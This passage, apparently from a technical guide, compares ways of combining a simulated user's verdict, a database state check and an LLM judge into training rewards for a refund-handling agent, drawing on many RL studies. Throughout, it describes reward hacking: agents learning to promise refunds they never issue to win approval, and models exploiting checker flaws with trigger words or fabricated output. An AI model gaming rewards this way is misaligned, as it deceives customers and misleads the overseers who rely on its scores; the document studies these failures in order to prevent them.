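| Weighted sum, w = 0.3 | 85.5% | 0.76 | 75.0% | 0.61 |
| Gate | 95.6% | 0.846 | 94.8% | 0.838 |

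Requiring both signals to pass gives the highest precision, but the gap between the acceptance rates for successes and failures is 0.015 smaller than with the state check alone. Adding the user verdict removes 15 of the 25 failures that the state check accepted, but also 22.5 of the 450 successes it accepted. These are 3% of all failures and 4.5% of all successes. In general, adding the user verdict u to the state check s widens the gap only if u = 0, s = 1 is more common among failures than among successes. A developer can calculate both rates from the labelled sample.

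After exploitation, the user verdict removes only 2.5 of the 25 failures and still rejects 22.5 successes, so including it in the "both must pass" rule now does much more harm than good. That rule doesn't become dangerous, because the state check still blocks most failures, but the "either may pass" rule becomes almost useless.

These figures assume that the two signals' errors are independent, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. Whatever the correlation, the share of failures that pass both signals can't exceed the smaller of the two false accept rates, which is 5% here. In that worst case, the simulated user approves all 25 failures that passed the state check, and the precision of "both must pass" drops to 94.5%, just below that of the state check alone.

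Correlation between the signals can even change which rule is better. In the previous section's invented sample, the user verdict accepted 90% of successes and 52.5% of failures, while the state check accepted 95% and 27.5%. A developer who assumed independence would expect "both must pass" to have a gap of 0.711 between its acceptance rates for successes and failures, better than the state check's 0.675. But the sample had more shared false accepts than independence predicts, and the actual gap was 0.625, worse than the state check's. A developer should therefore count how often the signals pass together in the labelled episodes rather than multiply their separate rates.

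Correlation among successes helps this rule, since two signals that reject the same successes reject fewer in total. The weighted sum's gap doesn't depend on correlation, because it is always w times the user verdict's gap plus (1 − w) times the state check's.

### What research on noisy rewards predicts

The gap has a name in statistics, Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a theory of how it affects training with GRPO. The average reward of successes exceeds that of failures by J, and GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by J/σ. In their simplest model, with one kind of success and one kind of failure, the share p of attempts that fail changes at the rate

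dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, failures die out. If J is zero, the agent drifts, and if J is negative, training makes it worse. Errors that leave J positive slow learning down but don't change where it ends.

Under this model, dividing the gap by σ gives a more useful comparison than J alone because σ also depends on the rule. It also works for rules with partial credit. The next table gives this ratio when half of the attempts succeed, again assuming independent errors. A perfect signal would score 2. In the last column, u has its original error rates and we assume the state check rejects half of all successes, perhaps because many target states leave out valid solutions.

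| Rule | Original rates | u accepts 90% of failures | s rejects half of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User verdict alone | 1.17 | 0.19 | 1.17 |
| State check alone | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.01 |
| Both must pass | 1.68 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Either may pass | 1.25 | 0.41 | 1.19 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.3 | 1.74 | 1.67 | 1.27 |
| Gate | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.04 |

The weighted sum does surprisingly well. Its gap is smaller than the gate's, but averaging two signals with independent errors also reduces the noise. If errors were random, the weighted sum would be a reasonable choice, especially with a poor state check.

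The best rule also depends on how often the agent succeeds. With the original rates, "both must pass" is about 10% faster than the state check alone when 10% of attempts succeed, but about 6% slower when 80% do. The two rules are equally fast at a success rate of about 41%. The stricter rule helps when successes are rare, because most accepted episodes could easily be false accepts, but it also rejects more real successes, which matters more as they become common.

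Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs while randomly flipping the unit-test verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. After two passes through the training data, it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0 and 0.16% with J = −0.1. Large differences in J did predict the results.

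A difference of 0.015 in J would be too small to detect in any realistic comparison of training runs. Going from J = 0.7 to J = 1 gained 2.2 points in that experiment, so at the same rate 0.015 would add about a tenth of a point. J also doesn't fully determine the result. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false rejects but 14.6% when all were false accepts. The formula offers an explanation. With only about 13% of attempts succeeding, it predicts learning more than twice as fast with the false rejects. Above a 50% success rate, it predicts faster learning with the false accepts.

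Some real errors behave much like random flips, though they aren't random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code tests that naturally let some wrong programs through. J was positive, and the wrong programs did not take over in any of the three model families, as the theory predicts. In one family, their share declined.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an exception even with random errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although J was still 0.4. The survey also found no study that trains an agent while examining errors in how its actions are checked. Nearly everything known about noisy rewards comes from maths and programming, so applying it to refunds is an extrapolation.

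Errors at the same overall rate can also have different effects depending on how they are distributed among groups of attempts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems with 10% of verdicts reversed. The final score was 0.884 without noise, 0.883 when they reversed every verdict in randomly chosen groups, and 0.863 when they reversed verdicts individually. Reversing a whole group trains the agent in exactly the wrong direction, but the correct groups outnumber the reversed ones and largely cancel their effect. Reversing individual verdicts scrambles the ranking of attempts within each group.

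A wrong target state also affects a whole group, but the error persists. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so their reassuring result doesn't cover this case. If no attempt, correct or incorrect, matches the target, "both must pass" and the gate give every attempt zero reward, and the agent learns nothing from the task. Under the weighted sum and "either may pass", the reward then depends only on the simulated user's verdict.

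Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize precision or J. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues in support of precision and Rad and colleagues in support of J. But Plesner and colleagues write that their experiments don't establish a general preference. They trained with two language models as judges, both of which accepted more than 90% of correct results. The judge with lower precision led to a much lower best score (0.704 against 0.871), but the judges also differed in other ways. The dispute matters little for the refund agent because "both must pass" and the state check alone have such similar J values.

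### Errors that the agent can learn to cause

The theory treats false accepts as random, but an agent can learn to produce them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that was correct except for one planted flaw. When the flaw was a false reject, training was slower but usually recovered. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. False accepts did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled, ending at 64.3% by Gupta and Joshi's account, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write code-like text and make up the output.

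The error rate at the start didn't predict which of these would happen. In another experiment the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, and its false accept rate climbed to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Accepting only answers that were slightly too high, or only those slightly too low, reduced the initial false accepts but made the final result worse. The outcome depended more on how common the triggering behaviour was at first, and whether answers containing it tended to be correct.

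The obvious trigger for the simulated user is a message that the refund is on its way. This message is common from the start and usually accompanies a real refund. By analogy, an agent trained on u alone would probably plateau. It would learn to send the message every time, the simulated user would approve of nearly everything, and the agent would have little reason to get the refund right.

The main argument for the gate over the weighted sum is that the sum can reward a failed attempt for convincing the user. Under the sum, promising a refund without issuing it earns 0.3, while a real refund earns 1. On a hard task where no attempt passes the state check, only the user verdict distinguishes the attempts. The agent then learns from whichever failure was most convincing, and group normalization magnifies the small difference in reward. The gate gives all of these attempts zero.

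Lowering the weight on the easier signal may not stop it from dominating. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems correctly and in under 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Under GRPO, halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong answers on AIME competition problems by less than half a percentage point. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers, which is a gate of the form c(0.5 + 0.5l) up to scale, where c is correctness and l is length.

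With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3% but lowered it by about a point on three of the four other test sets. With the paper's own algorithm, which normalizes the two rewards separately, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and accuracy on the other sets changed little or improved. Overlong answers became more common in both cases. The gate shifted priority toward correctness, but the size of the accuracy gain depended on the training algorithm.

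In the closest test from customer service, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about a company's referral programme. They scored each answer on p, how well the records the agent retrieved support its claims, and c, how much of a human operator's verified answer it covers. Rewarding coverage alone produced an agent that addressed the customer's need in 86.8% of cases, but a judge flagged 76.7% of its answers for unsupported claims or broken rules. Rewarding support alone lowered these figures to 61.8% and 24.8%.

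They then compared two ways of joining the signals. The harmonic mean, 2pc/(p + c), is equivalent to requiring both to pass when the signals are yes-or-no. The gate, p(0.3 + 0.7c), still gives some reward to a supported answer with no coverage. With the other parts of the reward held fixed, switching to the gate cut flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3%, and the share that addressed the customer's need rose slightly, from 59.1% to 60.5%. They attribute this to the harmonic mean, under which an answer with low coverage gains little from being accurate.

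This supports keeping partial credit for the more trustworthy signal. It doesn't show how to weight u and s, because p and c are graded scores and this agent only looks things up. In a live test, the finished agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's existing bot, but the test compared whole systems, not rules for joining the signals.

### Matching the rule to the task

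"Both must pass" is attractive when a false accept does serious harm, as when the agent can send money to the wrong account. In the 1,000-episode example, the rule prevents 15 false accepts but adds 22.5 false rejects, so it is worthwhile if a false accept does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false reject. Once the agent has learned to exploit the user verdict, a false accept must do more than 9 times as much harm. The rule therefore needs a second signal that stays hard to fool, such as a user that has seen the state difference or a judge that reads both kinds of evidence.

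The "both must pass" rule also has an advantage on tasks that call for a refusal. On τ-bench's impossible airline tasks, the gate would give a reward of 0.7 to an agent that says nothing, while "both must pass" would give it zero if the simulated user withholds approval. But the simulated user may also withhold approval after a correct and polite refusal, and the rule would then penalize good service. Before using the rule on such tasks, the developer has to ask the simulated user whether the agent explained the decision rather than whether the user got what it wanted.

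How to handle an unreliable state check depends on which way it errs. If it accepts failed attempts, also requiring the user's approval can help, provided the user notices those failures. If it rejects valid solutions, accepting an attempt that passes either check seems like the natural remedy, and a version of this works in maths. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which consults a small language model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. This improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per training step by 6%.

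The user verdict is too lenient to pass an episode on its own. In the original example, "either may pass" rescues 47.5 of the 50 successes that the state check rejected, but it also admits 190 more failures. For this rule to widen the gap between successes and failures, the user verdict would have to accept fewer than 10% of failures, and it accepts 40%. The comparison of signal strength suggests that a weighted sum is the better stopgap on the affected tasks until someone repairs the target states, but only while the agent hasn't learned to exploit the user. Stoianov and colleagues use another compromise for a signal that shouldn't be able to reduce the reward to zero. They multiply the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g is a judge's score for following the rules, so even the worst score leaves 40% of the reward. If s replaced g, though, the agent could again earn some reward for a convincing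 false promise.

The gate fits best when the state check is sound but the database can't show the quality of service. The agent that refunded $40 and wrote only that the case was closed did the most important part of the job. The "both must pass" rule would give it the same reward as an agent that did nothing, and the state check alone would give it the full reward. The gate gives it 0.7, so the agent can still earn more by telling the customer where the money went.

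## Setting the weights in training

Because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others at the same task, it can reduce or cancel a weight's effect. A developer might give the user verdict a weight of only 0.01 as a precaution, but on the hardest tasks the agent would still learn only from that verdict.

### Four attempts at one refund

An attempt's advantage, again, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent attempts the refund four times and produces each of the four endings once. With equal weights on u and s, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the differences are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference:

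√((0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4) = 0.354

Dividing by 0.354 gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The same steps give these results for the other rules:

| Rule | u = 1, s = 1 | u = 1, s = 0 | u = 0, s = 1 | u = 0, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighted sum | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.3 | 1.31 | −0.53 | 0.53 | −1.31 |
| Both must pass | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Gate, s(0.7 + 0.3u) | 1.31 | −0.97 | 0.63 | −0.97 |

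Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when it calculates the standard deviation. That multiplies every number in this table by 0.87 and leaves the pattern unchanged.

With equal weights, training neither encourages nor discourages the empty promise (u = 1, s = 0) or the unexplained refund (u = 0, s = 1). If both signals must pass, training discourages both equally. With the gate, training encourages the unexplained refund about half as strongly as a complete success and discourages the empty promise as much as doing nothing.

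The weighted sum with w = 0.3 also discourages the empty promise, even though it gives that attempt a reward of 0.3, because the other attempts earned 0.57 on average. Whether partial reward for a false promise is harmful therefore depends on how much the agent's other attempts earn.

### When every attempt fails

On a harder task, all four attempts might miss the target state. In two, the agent promises money it never sends, and the customer approves. In the other two, the customer gets nothing and says so. The weighted sum gives rewards of w, w, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both w/2, so w cancels and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

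This happens with any positive weight. GRPO software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but with a constant of 0.000001 and a weight of 0.01, the advantages are still ±0.9998. Training pushes the agent toward false promises almost as strongly as toward real refunds on easier tasks. It also pushes the agent away from the failed attempts in which it honestly told the customer it couldn't issue the refund.

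The gate and the "both must pass" rule avoid this by giving all four attempts zero, but the agent then learns nothing from the task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 10%, that is 66% of groups of four, 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of sixteen. Because tasks vary in difficulty, the real share is higher than the average success rate suggests. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a small model failed all eight attempts on 45.6% of the problems in a maths training set, and still on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

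There is good evidence that a small extra reward can dominate an agent's training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a reward of 10 for finishing a task and 0 for failing. Some agents also earned a small reward for correctly predicting what they would observe next. A 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 49.5% of validation tasks without the extra reward and on 1.0% with it. The model trained with the extra reward had learned to stay in situations where its predictions always came true. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the extra reward, and the success rate ended at 1% or lower with all three.

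An agent can learn to predict observations without doing the task, just as it can learn to please a simulated user without doing it. But Wang's agents earned the extra reward at every step and could control it more directly than an agent can control a simulated user's verdict, so a single verdict at the end of a conversation may do less damage.

Wang also tested several remedies for the collapse. When GRPO subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the agent with the extra reward reached 51.6%. Discarding every group in which all attempts failed gave 39.6%. Most variants ran only once, so differences of a few points mean little, but both remedies clearly prevented the collapse. Removing the division after an agent had collapsed didn't restore its performance, so the remedies had to be in place early.

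Without the division, the advantages in the hard refund task are ±w/2, or ±0.005 for a weight of 0.01. The update still goes in the wrong direction, but the weight now limits its size. Even then, the extra reward may not be worth including. In Wang's experiment, an agent trained with neither the division nor the extra reward reached 52.6%, so the extra reward had contributed nothing.

### Partial credit for changes to the database

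Rewarding progress toward the target state is a better way to get a signal from hard tasks. Suppose the customer wants the $40 refund and a change of address. The state check could give 0.5 for each. If one of four attempts changes the address and the other three change nothing, GRPO gives the first an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, regardless of what the agent told the customer. A gate can use this progress score in place of s.

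The credit should depend on the target state and disappear if the agent makes changes that aren't part of it. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes a looser bonus for agents that operate desktop software. The agent earns it once for each new tool call that succeeds and does more than read data, even if the task fails. This limit stops the agent from repeating a call to collect more bonuses, but a refund agent could still earn one by putting the $40 on a gift card.

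Partial credit doesn't suit some tasks. The original refund needs only one change, and sending the right amount to the wrong card isn't a partial success. Cancelling a flight without booking the replacement leaves the customer worse off than doing nothing. Since normalization magnifies partial credit just as it magnifies approval, a small reward for the cancellation could strongly reinforce cancelling without rebooking.

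Rewarding individual tool calls can make an agent worse, even when the rewards look sensible. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents on τ-bench's airline tasks with a simulated user, a final reward for matching the target state, and extra rewards at each turn. A tool call earned 1 if it was identical to one in the reference solution, 0.3 if it only looked something up, and 0.1 if it made any other change to the database. Training with these extra rewards lowered a 30-billion-parameter model's pass rate on test conversations from 58.0% to 54.0%, while training with only the final reward raised it to 68.0%.

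They then checked which calls were associated with success. Lookups were about equally common in successful and failed attempts (50.1% and 50.0%), so they stopped rewarding lookups. Database changes outside the reference solution were more common in failed attempts, so these now reduce the agent's reward by 0.1. With this revised reward and a different advantage formula, the model reached 69.5%.

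That is only 1.5 points better than the final reward alone, or three of the 200 test conversations. Modecrua and colleagues also attribute about 70% of the first design's poor result to a lower learning rate. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for partial credit, but the check is easy to run and worth copying. Before rewarding a step, a developer can count how often it appears in successful and failed attempts. Penalizing every change outside the reference solution is riskier, because an agent that finds a valid alternative would lose reward.

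### Normalizing each signal separately

GDPO, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues developed, changes the order of the calculation. GRPO adds the rewards together and then normalizes the total. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first, then adds the results:

A_i = w (u_i − mean(u)) / std(u) + (1 − w) (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s)

It then subtracts the mean of these values across the whole training batch, which contains many tasks, and divides by their standard deviation.

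GDPO is meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose the agent makes two attempts at a task. In one case, the first attempt passes both the user verdict and the state check, and the second fails both. In another, the first attempt passes only the state check, and the second again fails both. GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 in each case, although the attempts differ much more in quality in the first. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only which reward was larger. Under GDPO with equal weights, the advantages in the first case are twice as large as in the second.

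For the four different endings of the refund, GDPO gives the same pattern as GRPO because u and s vary equally. The two methods differ on the hard task, where the state check is 0 for every attempt and contributes nothing, while the user verdict contributes +w or −w. GDPO's last step divides the advantages for every task in the batch by the same number, so a small weight still produces small advantages. If the batch contains this hard task and the four different endings, the advantages on the hard task are ±0.52 with w = 0.3 and ±0.014 with w = 0.01, compared with ±1 under GRPO.

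GDPO restores the weight's effect, but it still trains the agent to please the user without acting. The weight's effect also depends on the rest of the batch. If no attempt at any task reaches its target state, GDPO's last step scales the user verdict back up to about full strength. Wang tested a similar method, and the agent avoided total collapse but reached only 31.2%, compared with 49.5% with no extra reward.

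GDPO can also exaggerate the effect of a rare verdict. Suppose that in eight attempts the agent completes three refunds properly, issues one without explaining it, and promises four that it never issues. The simulated user approves all but the unexplained refund. That rejection is 2.65 standard deviations below the mean of u. With w = 0.3, the unexplained refund gets 0.7 for passing the state check and −0.79 for the rejection, for a total of −0.09. Under GRPO, with the same weight, its advantage is +0.27. If the simulated user rejected the attempt by mistake, GDPO would discourage a good refund.

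GDPO mostly did better than GRPO in experiments, but the gains were modest. Liu and colleagues trained small models to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% accuracy with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format about equally often with both.

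They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the remedy that worked best for Wang. The smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format. The correctness reward was between −3 and 3 and the format reward only 0 or 1, so correctness may have outweighed format. This is less of a concern for the refund agent, because its user verdict and state check use the same scale.

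A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to give short, correct answers to maths problems solved 29.4% of the AIME competition problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training, the model had solved 29.8%, so GDPO cut overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. In programming tasks with three rewards, the two algorithms had similar pass rates on all four test sets, but GDPO's programs crashed or failed to compile slightly less often.

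A later comparison is less favourable to GDPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling training and tested the models on a newer version of the same benchmark. GDPO scored higher with the smaller model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lower with the larger one (35.6% against 36.3%).

A developer can also use GDPO with the gate, which equals 0.7s + 0.3us, by treating s and the product us as the two rewards and normalizing them separately. On the hard task both are zero for every attempt, so the false promises earn nothing. For the four different endings, the advantages before the batch step are 1.22, −0.87, 0.53 and −0.87. For the refund agent, it makes sense to put the gate in place first and tune the 0.3 afterwards. Liu and colleagues' maths experiments support this order. Once they gave the reward for short answers only to correct ones, lowering its weight steadily produced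 more overlong answers on the MATH test set, as it should, with both GRPO and GDPO.

### Gating and mixing in mathematics

The most detailed comparisons of gating with mixing come from maths, where a program checks the final answer and a second model scores the reasoning steps. The program is like the database state check, but the second model has access to much more information than a simulated customer does.

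Agrawal and colleagues use the second model only when every attempt at a problem fails the program's check. The model then scores each step of the reasoning, and each step gets credit for its own score and the scores of the steps after it. If some attempts pass and others fail, the advantages depend only on the program's check.

This raised average accuracy on six test sets from 24.8% to 27.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The improvements of about 20% and 12% reported in the paper are averages of relative gains. The bigger model's largest relative gain, on the AIME problems, amounts to one more correct answer out of 30. The gate had a clearer effect. The smaller model solved 27.7% of the AMC competition problems when trained with the gate, but only 7.2% when trained on the step scores alone.

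They also mixed the two signals on every problem by adding the program's verdict to each step's score with a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Raising the weight didn't consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. This is evidence against mixing, though they didn't test weights large enough for the program's verdict to dominate.

Using the simulated user as the second model in this design would be a mistake, because its verdict would determine the reward exactly when every attempt had failed, which is when it rewards false promises. The second signal has to contain evidence of progress, as a score for reasoning steps does. Even then, there is little evidence of progress on the hardest problems. When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had always failed, the gated model's reasoning scored higher on a separate scoring model not used in training, at 0.142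 against 0.033 for a model trained on overall step scores. But both models answered correctly less than 2% of the time.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses the second model on every problem but limits its influence. Its method, HERO, first separates the attempts that pass the program's check from those that fail. It then rescales the second model's scores within each group, to between −0.05 and 0.05 for failed attempts and between 0.95 and 1.05 for successful ones, so a failed attempt can never outscore a successful one. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the second model's scores vary widely.

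After training on problems with easily checked answers, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.0% accuracy on four test sets with HERO, 58.3% with the program alone and 56.4% with the second model alone. Ordinary weighted sums, with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the program, gave 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9%. On a test set with answers that are harder to check, HERO reached 73.2% and the best weighted sum reached 61.4%.

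Most of HERO's advantage over weighted sums would disappear with a yes-or-no user verdict. HERO would then give 1.05 to a complete success, 0.95 to an unexplained refund, 0.05 to an empty promise and −0.05 to an attempt that fails both. Those rewards equal s + 0.1u − 0.05, which GRPO treats as a weighted sum with about 9% of the weight on the user. On the hard task, GRPO would rescale 0.05 and −0.05 to ±1, as it would with any other weighted sum.

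Tao and colleagues consider the second model's ability to distinguish between failures a strength. Adding graded scores for incorrect answers alone raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easily checked problems. In maths, one wrong answer can be much closer to a solution than another. A simulated customer's approval of an empty promise doesn't show how close the refund agent came to succeeding, so the agent's reward should use the user verdict only to rank attempts that pass the state check.

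### Changing the weights during training

Agents learn some rewards faster than others, so weights that suit the start of training may not suit the end. SAW, the method from He and colleagues, recalculates the weights for every batch. It sets each reward's weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A reward that nearly every attempt earns has a low coefficient, so it gets little weight.

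For a yes-or-no signal that passes a share m of attempts, the ratio is √((1 − m)/m). If the simulated user approves 90% of attempts and 30% pass the state check, the ratios are 0.33 and 1.53, so the user verdict gets 18% of the weight. This is reasonable early in training, when the agent gets the user's approval more easily than it reaches the target state.

In the tool-calling experiment, adding SAW to GRPO raised the smaller model's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5%, but the larger model's by less than 0.1 points. Adding SAW to GDPO raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.2 points and the larger model's by 1.0 points. On a summarization task scored out of 20, SAW raised the total score from 18.2 to 18.8 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. SAW made each training step less than 3% slower. Each score is an average of four evaluations, which reduces random variation from testing but may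 not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

The main danger for the refund agent is that SAW measures how much a signal varies, not how trustworthy it is. Suppose the agent improves until 90% of its attempts pass the state check, while a demanding simulated user approves only 60%. SAW would then give the user verdict 71% of the weight. If no attempt in a batch passed the state check, s wouldn't vary at all, so the user verdict would get all the weight when the state check is most needed.

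The gate removes much of this danger. If SAW sets the weights on s and us, a batch in which no attempt passes the state check earns no reward under any weights. Because us can't pass more often than s, the weight on us is always at least as large as the weight on s. If 60% of attempts pass the state check and 50% pass both checks, us gets 55% of the weight. An unexplained refund would then earn 0.45 instead of 0.7, so a developer who wants it to keep earning 0.7 should use fixed weights instead of SAW.

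## Having a judge read the conversation and the database changes

Every rule so far computes the reward from two yes-or-no answers, which discards most of the evidence. If the simulated user approves but the state check fails, the agent may have lied about a refund, or it may have found a valid solution that the task's author missed. A formula gives both cases the same reward, but someone who read the conversation alongside the list of changed records could usually distinguish them. A developer can have another language model, the *judge*, read the conversation and the changes, and use its verdict as the reward.

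The judge is separate from the simulated user. It starts after the conversation has ended, and reads the messages, tool calls, and tool results. Unlike the simulated user, it can safely be given the target state, because it can't reveal that state to the agent. In the refund episodes, it would see that the agent promised $40 without changing the database, or that the money went to a gift card when policy required the original card.

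In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) simulate customer service at PayPal with separate models. One plays the customer, others imitate the tools, and another infers from the tool calls what a real database would contain. A judge then compares the conversation and the inferred final state with what the scenario's author expected, and chooses one of three labels: goal completed, not completed because of a user error, or not completed because of an agent error. In training, a developer could use the user-error label to discard episodes that the simulated customer spoiled instead of penalizing the agent for them.

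### Agent World Model

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge, a database check and a combination of the two as training rewards. Its system, Agent World Model, uses a language model to write practice services such as shops, travel sites and music players, each with a database, tools and ten tasks. The agents trained on 526 of the 1,000 services the system produced.

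For each task, the language model also writes a program that compares the database before and after the episode. In the combined reward, this program only gathers evidence. One task is to add the song "Blinding Lights" to a playlist called "Driving Vibes". The program reports whether the song and the playlist exist, how many songs the playlist had before and after, which ones are new, and whether the right song is among them. The judge, GPT-5, receives this report, the full record of the episode, and a description of what success and failure should look like in the database. It then picks one of four labels:

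| Label | When it applies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The agent carried out every required step and the database confirms it | 1.0 |
| Partially Completed | The agent made some progress, or the database doesn't fully match | 0.1 |
| Agent Error | The agent made a mistake, such as using invalid arguments | 0 |
| Environment Error | A fault in the service blocked the agent | 0 |

A badly formatted tool call ends the episode immediately with a reward of −1.

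The rewards for partial completion and for blocked attempts are worth reconsidering before anyone copies them. The system uses GRPO with 16 attempts per task, so if one attempt earns 0.1 for partial completion and the rest earn 0, training reinforces it as strongly as a single complete success among failures. An agent blocked by a server fault earns 0, the same as one that made a mistake. About 4% of training episodes ran into runtime errors, and it would be safer to leave blocked attempts out of the group. *ParaAgent* (2026), a system for training agents to use tools, similarly flags technical failures of the judge instead of scoring them.

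The judge's instructions define "Completed" much like the "both must pass" rule, but they also tell the judge not to rely fully on the program's results, because those may be wrong. The judge can therefore overrule the program. In one example, an agent tried to create a routine, but the service misbehaved and the database didn't change. A program that expected a new record would have failed the agent, but the judge concluded from the tool calls that it had succeeded. In another example, an error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate. The record of the episode looked fine because the tool calls succeeded, but the program's report showed that the original event hadn't changed, and the judge failed the attempt.

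Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model with each version of the reward: the judge reading only the record of the episode, the database program alone, and the judge reading both. These are the resulting pass rates on τ²-bench, in percent:

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Judge only | Program only | Judge with program's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 15.83 | 15.65 | 14.93 | 22.57 |
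| 8 billion | 26.44 | 26.44 | 29.59 | 33.45 |
| 14 billion | 36.69 | 31.03 | 29.50 | 39.03 |

The combination did best at every model size. On τ²-bench, the program alone did better than the judge alone only for the 8-billion-parameter model, although Wang and colleagues write that the program alone improves on the judge alone. Across their three benchmarks and three model sizes, the judge alone did better in six of nine comparisons. Training the largest model with either one alone lowered its score, by 5.7 points with the judge and 7.2 with the program.

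Part of the combination's advantage could have come from partial credit, which the program-only reward didn't offer. The largest model also trained for only 32 steps, compared with up to 96 for the others, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. Even with the combined reward, that model's pass rate on the retail tasks fell slightly, from 65.35% to 63.60%. Still, the combination beat the better of the two single signals by 3.9 to 8 points at all three model sizes, which is unlikely to be chance. The judge cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 episodes, or less than a fifth of a cent per episode.

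The experiment is less informative about customer service than the choice of benchmark suggests. Each training task was a single, complete instruction with no simulated customer, so there was no user verdict and nobody for the agent to mislead. None of the tasks called for a refusal, and the formatting rule penalized refusals. The results therefore can't show whether a judge would catch an empty promise to a customer or reward an agent for correctly refusing a request.

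A reviewing model also found at least one bug in 74 of 100 sampled practice services. A judge that can overrule the database program helps most when the program is often wrong, so a developer who has checked every target state by hand should expect a smaller benefit.

### How far to trust the judge

To measure consistency, Wang and colleagues took 100 episodes from training and had each of three models judge every episode five times. At least one of the five verdicts differed from the majority in 9.2% of episodes with GPT-5.1, 18.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% with Qwen3.5. For these rates, "Completed" counts as a pass and every other label as a fail.

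In training, the judge gives only one verdict per episode, so these rates overstate the noise. The study also reports how often pairs of verdicts agreed, which implies that a single verdict differs from the same judge's majority about 3% of the time for GPT-5.1, 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7% for Qwen3.5. That is less noise than in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues, where reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered the final score by about two points. But the judge used in training was GPT-5, which was not one of these three. A judge can also be consistently wrong, and nobody compared these verdicts with the truth.

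To check their judge, Chuang and colleagues had two experts label 50 conversations. In 82.7% of cases, both experts agreed with the judge on whether the agent had completed the goal. The paper's summary reports more than 90% agreement between people and the judge. Both figures could be right, since three labels agree less often than two, but the paper doesn't report how often each expert agreed with the judge. Switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered five agents' completion rates by 5 to 12 points but didn't change their ranking.

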